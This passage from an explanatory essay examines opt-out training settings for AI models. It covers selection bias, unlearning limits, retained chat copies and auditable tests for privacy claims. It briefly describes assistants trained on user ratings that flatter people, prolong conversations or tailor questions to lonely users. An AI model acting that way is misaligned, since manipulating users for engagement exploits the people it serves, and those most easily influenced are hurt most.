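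### Who is missing from the data

The best argument for opt-out is that it gives the company data from a wider range of users. If only enthusiasts agree to training, the assistant learns what enthusiasts want. People with unusual tastes already do badly in Park and colleagues' model when a developer maximises the average, and they would do worse if few of them appeared in the data. OpenAI also argues that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate and safer, which benefits people who refuse as well as those who take part.

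But opt-out creates its own bias, because people who look for the switch differ from those who don't. Another hypothetical company uses thumbs-ups to decide whether its assistant should end answers with a teaser. Without a teaser, each of its 1,000 users would give a thumbs-up half the time. With a teaser, 700 of them would give a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and the other 300, who hate teasers, only 10% of the time. Of those 300, 240 have opted out.

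| Whose ratings count | Thumbs-up without the teaser | Thumbs-up with the teaser |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users | 50% | 45% |
| The 760 who haven't opted out | 50% | 56% |

If the company had everyone's ratings, it would drop the teaser. But the 240 users who opted out protected their privacy and also removed their complaints from the evidence, so the company will keep the teaser and all 1,000 users will get it.

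A company can correct for this if it knows who is missing. It could count each of the remaining 60 teaser-haters five times, which would bring the figure back to 45%. But it would have to know how users feel about teasers, and correcting for age or country wouldn't help much if teaser-haters are spread across both. A short anonymous survey of users who have opted out would be more useful, and so would a button for reporting an unwanted question that sends the company only the question.

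Opt-in could make the bias worse, since even more people would be missing from the data. A paid panel, like the one for product tests, would reduce it. The company would then be paying for the information it wants instead of relying on people not noticing the opt-out switch.

Whether a company uses opt-in or opt-out should depend on the purpose. Opt-out is reasonable for teaching an assistant which restaurants adults enjoyed, if the company makes refusing easy and limits what it infers. Most users would probably accept this use, and those who overlook the opt-out setting lose little. Companies should need users to opt in to training that increases time spent with the assistant, advertising profiles, and guesses about their health or loneliness. People who overlook an opt-out setting for those uses can lose much more, and some of them will be the people the company can influence most easily.

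### What a company can't take back

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning off training in Claude doesn't remove a user's data from models already trained or from training already under way. Other developers face the same limit because each step of training builds on the earlier ones. No part of the finished model holds one user's conversation on its own, so a company can't simply delete that conversation from the model.

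The only certain way to remove her influence is to train again without her data, which takes an enormous amount of computation for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce this. The developer divides the data into parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. If there are 20 equal parts and a user withdraws, the developer has to retrain only the model that used her data, which is at most 5% of the work. But each model is trained on less data, which can make the whole system less accurate, and a company would have to adopt this design before anyone opted out.

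Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. These are much faster but harder to trust. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the model retained about 21% of what it should have forgotten. When the researchers rounded the model's settings to fewer digits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Rounding erased many of the adjustments because they were so small.

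Even perfect unlearning wouldn't solve the woman's problem, because it aims to produce the model the company would have had without her data. In the example with 20 lonely users, the company could remove all influence of the data from the 15 who left, and the assistant would still ask them about their evenings because it would have learned to from the other five's data. To get rid of the question, the company has to change what it rewards or forbid the question, and then test whether a similar one replaces it.

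Opting out may also leave stored copies of a chat in place. Google separates chats from a user's account before sending them to service providers for review, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if she deletes her history. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified. This separation protects her privacy during review, but it also means that deleting the chat from her account doesn't delete the copy. A company should tell her this before it shares the conversation, since changing her settings afterwards won't remove the copy.

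Regulators can order a company to delete models trained on people's data, a remedy individuals lack. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled people about facial recognition and about deleting their data. Such an order removes a learned policy along with the data. It is too drastic a response to one person's change of mind, but it gives companies a reason to get permission before training.

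Encryption can prevent some of these problems. In September 2026 Meta announced a version of Muse, planned for later that year, that would encrypt conversations with a key only the user holds, so that Meta couldn't read them. Meta therefore couldn't train on those conversations, but this version could still use questions that Meta had developed from other people's conversations.

### An opt-out that someone can test

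Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* lists questions that people should ask companies, such as how to withdraw consent and how to delete the data an assistant has used. A company can answer with reassuring words, but bluffing is harder if each answer comes with a test that an auditor can run.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A separate choice for each of the six uses | Refuse one use at a time and check that the other five settings don't move |
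| Equal effort to accept and refuse | Ask 200 new users to accept and another 200 to refuse, then compare taps, time and how many succeed |
| No loss of unrelated features | Send the same 500 requests from accounts that have accepted and refused, then compare the tools, limits and quality of the answers |
| Persistence | Refuse, then install updates, accept new terms and sign in on another phone |
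| Removal from future training | Place invented conversations in test accounts, refuse, and search the next set of training data for them |
| Freedom to complain | Refuse training, rate a response, and check that the conversation stays out |
| A fixed questioning mode | Send the same 1,000 requests every month and compare the questions |

Current products pass some of these tests and would fail others. OpenAI used to turn off chat history for ChatGPT users who refused training, which Beebom called "punitive". Users can now refuse and keep their history. Google still links the two. Gemini users who turn off the Keep Activity setting also lose access to some connected services, including Google Workspace, and to Spark, a feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser. Saving an activity log doesn't require training on it, so a company could separate these uses.

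A company might argue that users provide data in exchange for a free service, so those who refuse should get less. OpenAI makes a similar trade with advertisements. Free users who turn them off get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. Such a trade is more acceptable when the company states it plainly and the reduction reflects what the service costs to run. The argument doesn't justify disconnecting a user's calendar because she won't help train a model.

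An opt-out also persists less reliably when people aren't signed in. ChatGPT applies a signed-in user's choice on both the web and their phone, but it saves the choice of someone without an account only in the browser they used. A notice could at least tell people about this limit.

Turning off training does not provide a fixed questioning mode, in which the restaurant assistant would choose its questions from a published list that people had written or approved. For example, it might ask about price and distance, show every restaurant that fits, and add nothing after the booking. It wouldn't adapt its questions to the user's mood or history, and the company wouldn't use time spent, return visits or ratings to choose them. The company could still correct mistakes, but only in numbered versions with a public explanation.

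The monthly test would catch questions that had changed without an announcement. An auditor should also compare invented users who differ only in signs of loneliness, as a developer would before release. Neither test would show that the original list was fair, so the auditor would also need to know how the company wrote it and whether diners who used it found restaurants they liked.

If the restaurant company builds its assistant on another company's language model, the supplier may have trained that model on user ratings, so even a new assistant could tend to flatter people or prolong conversations. A fixed list of approved questions limits the damage, because the model can only choose among them. The company would also have to stop the model from adding its own remarks to those questions, and ask the supplier what behavior it had rewarded in training.

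Some users would find the fixed mode less helpful. A person with a complicated request might want an assistant that asks about things not on the list. She could switch to the learned mode, provided the company told her what it was trained to increase. If the company trains the learned mode for engagement, it should make the fixed mode the default. Otherwise, in the example with 20 lonely users, the five who never looked for a switch would miss the safer questions that the other 15 got.
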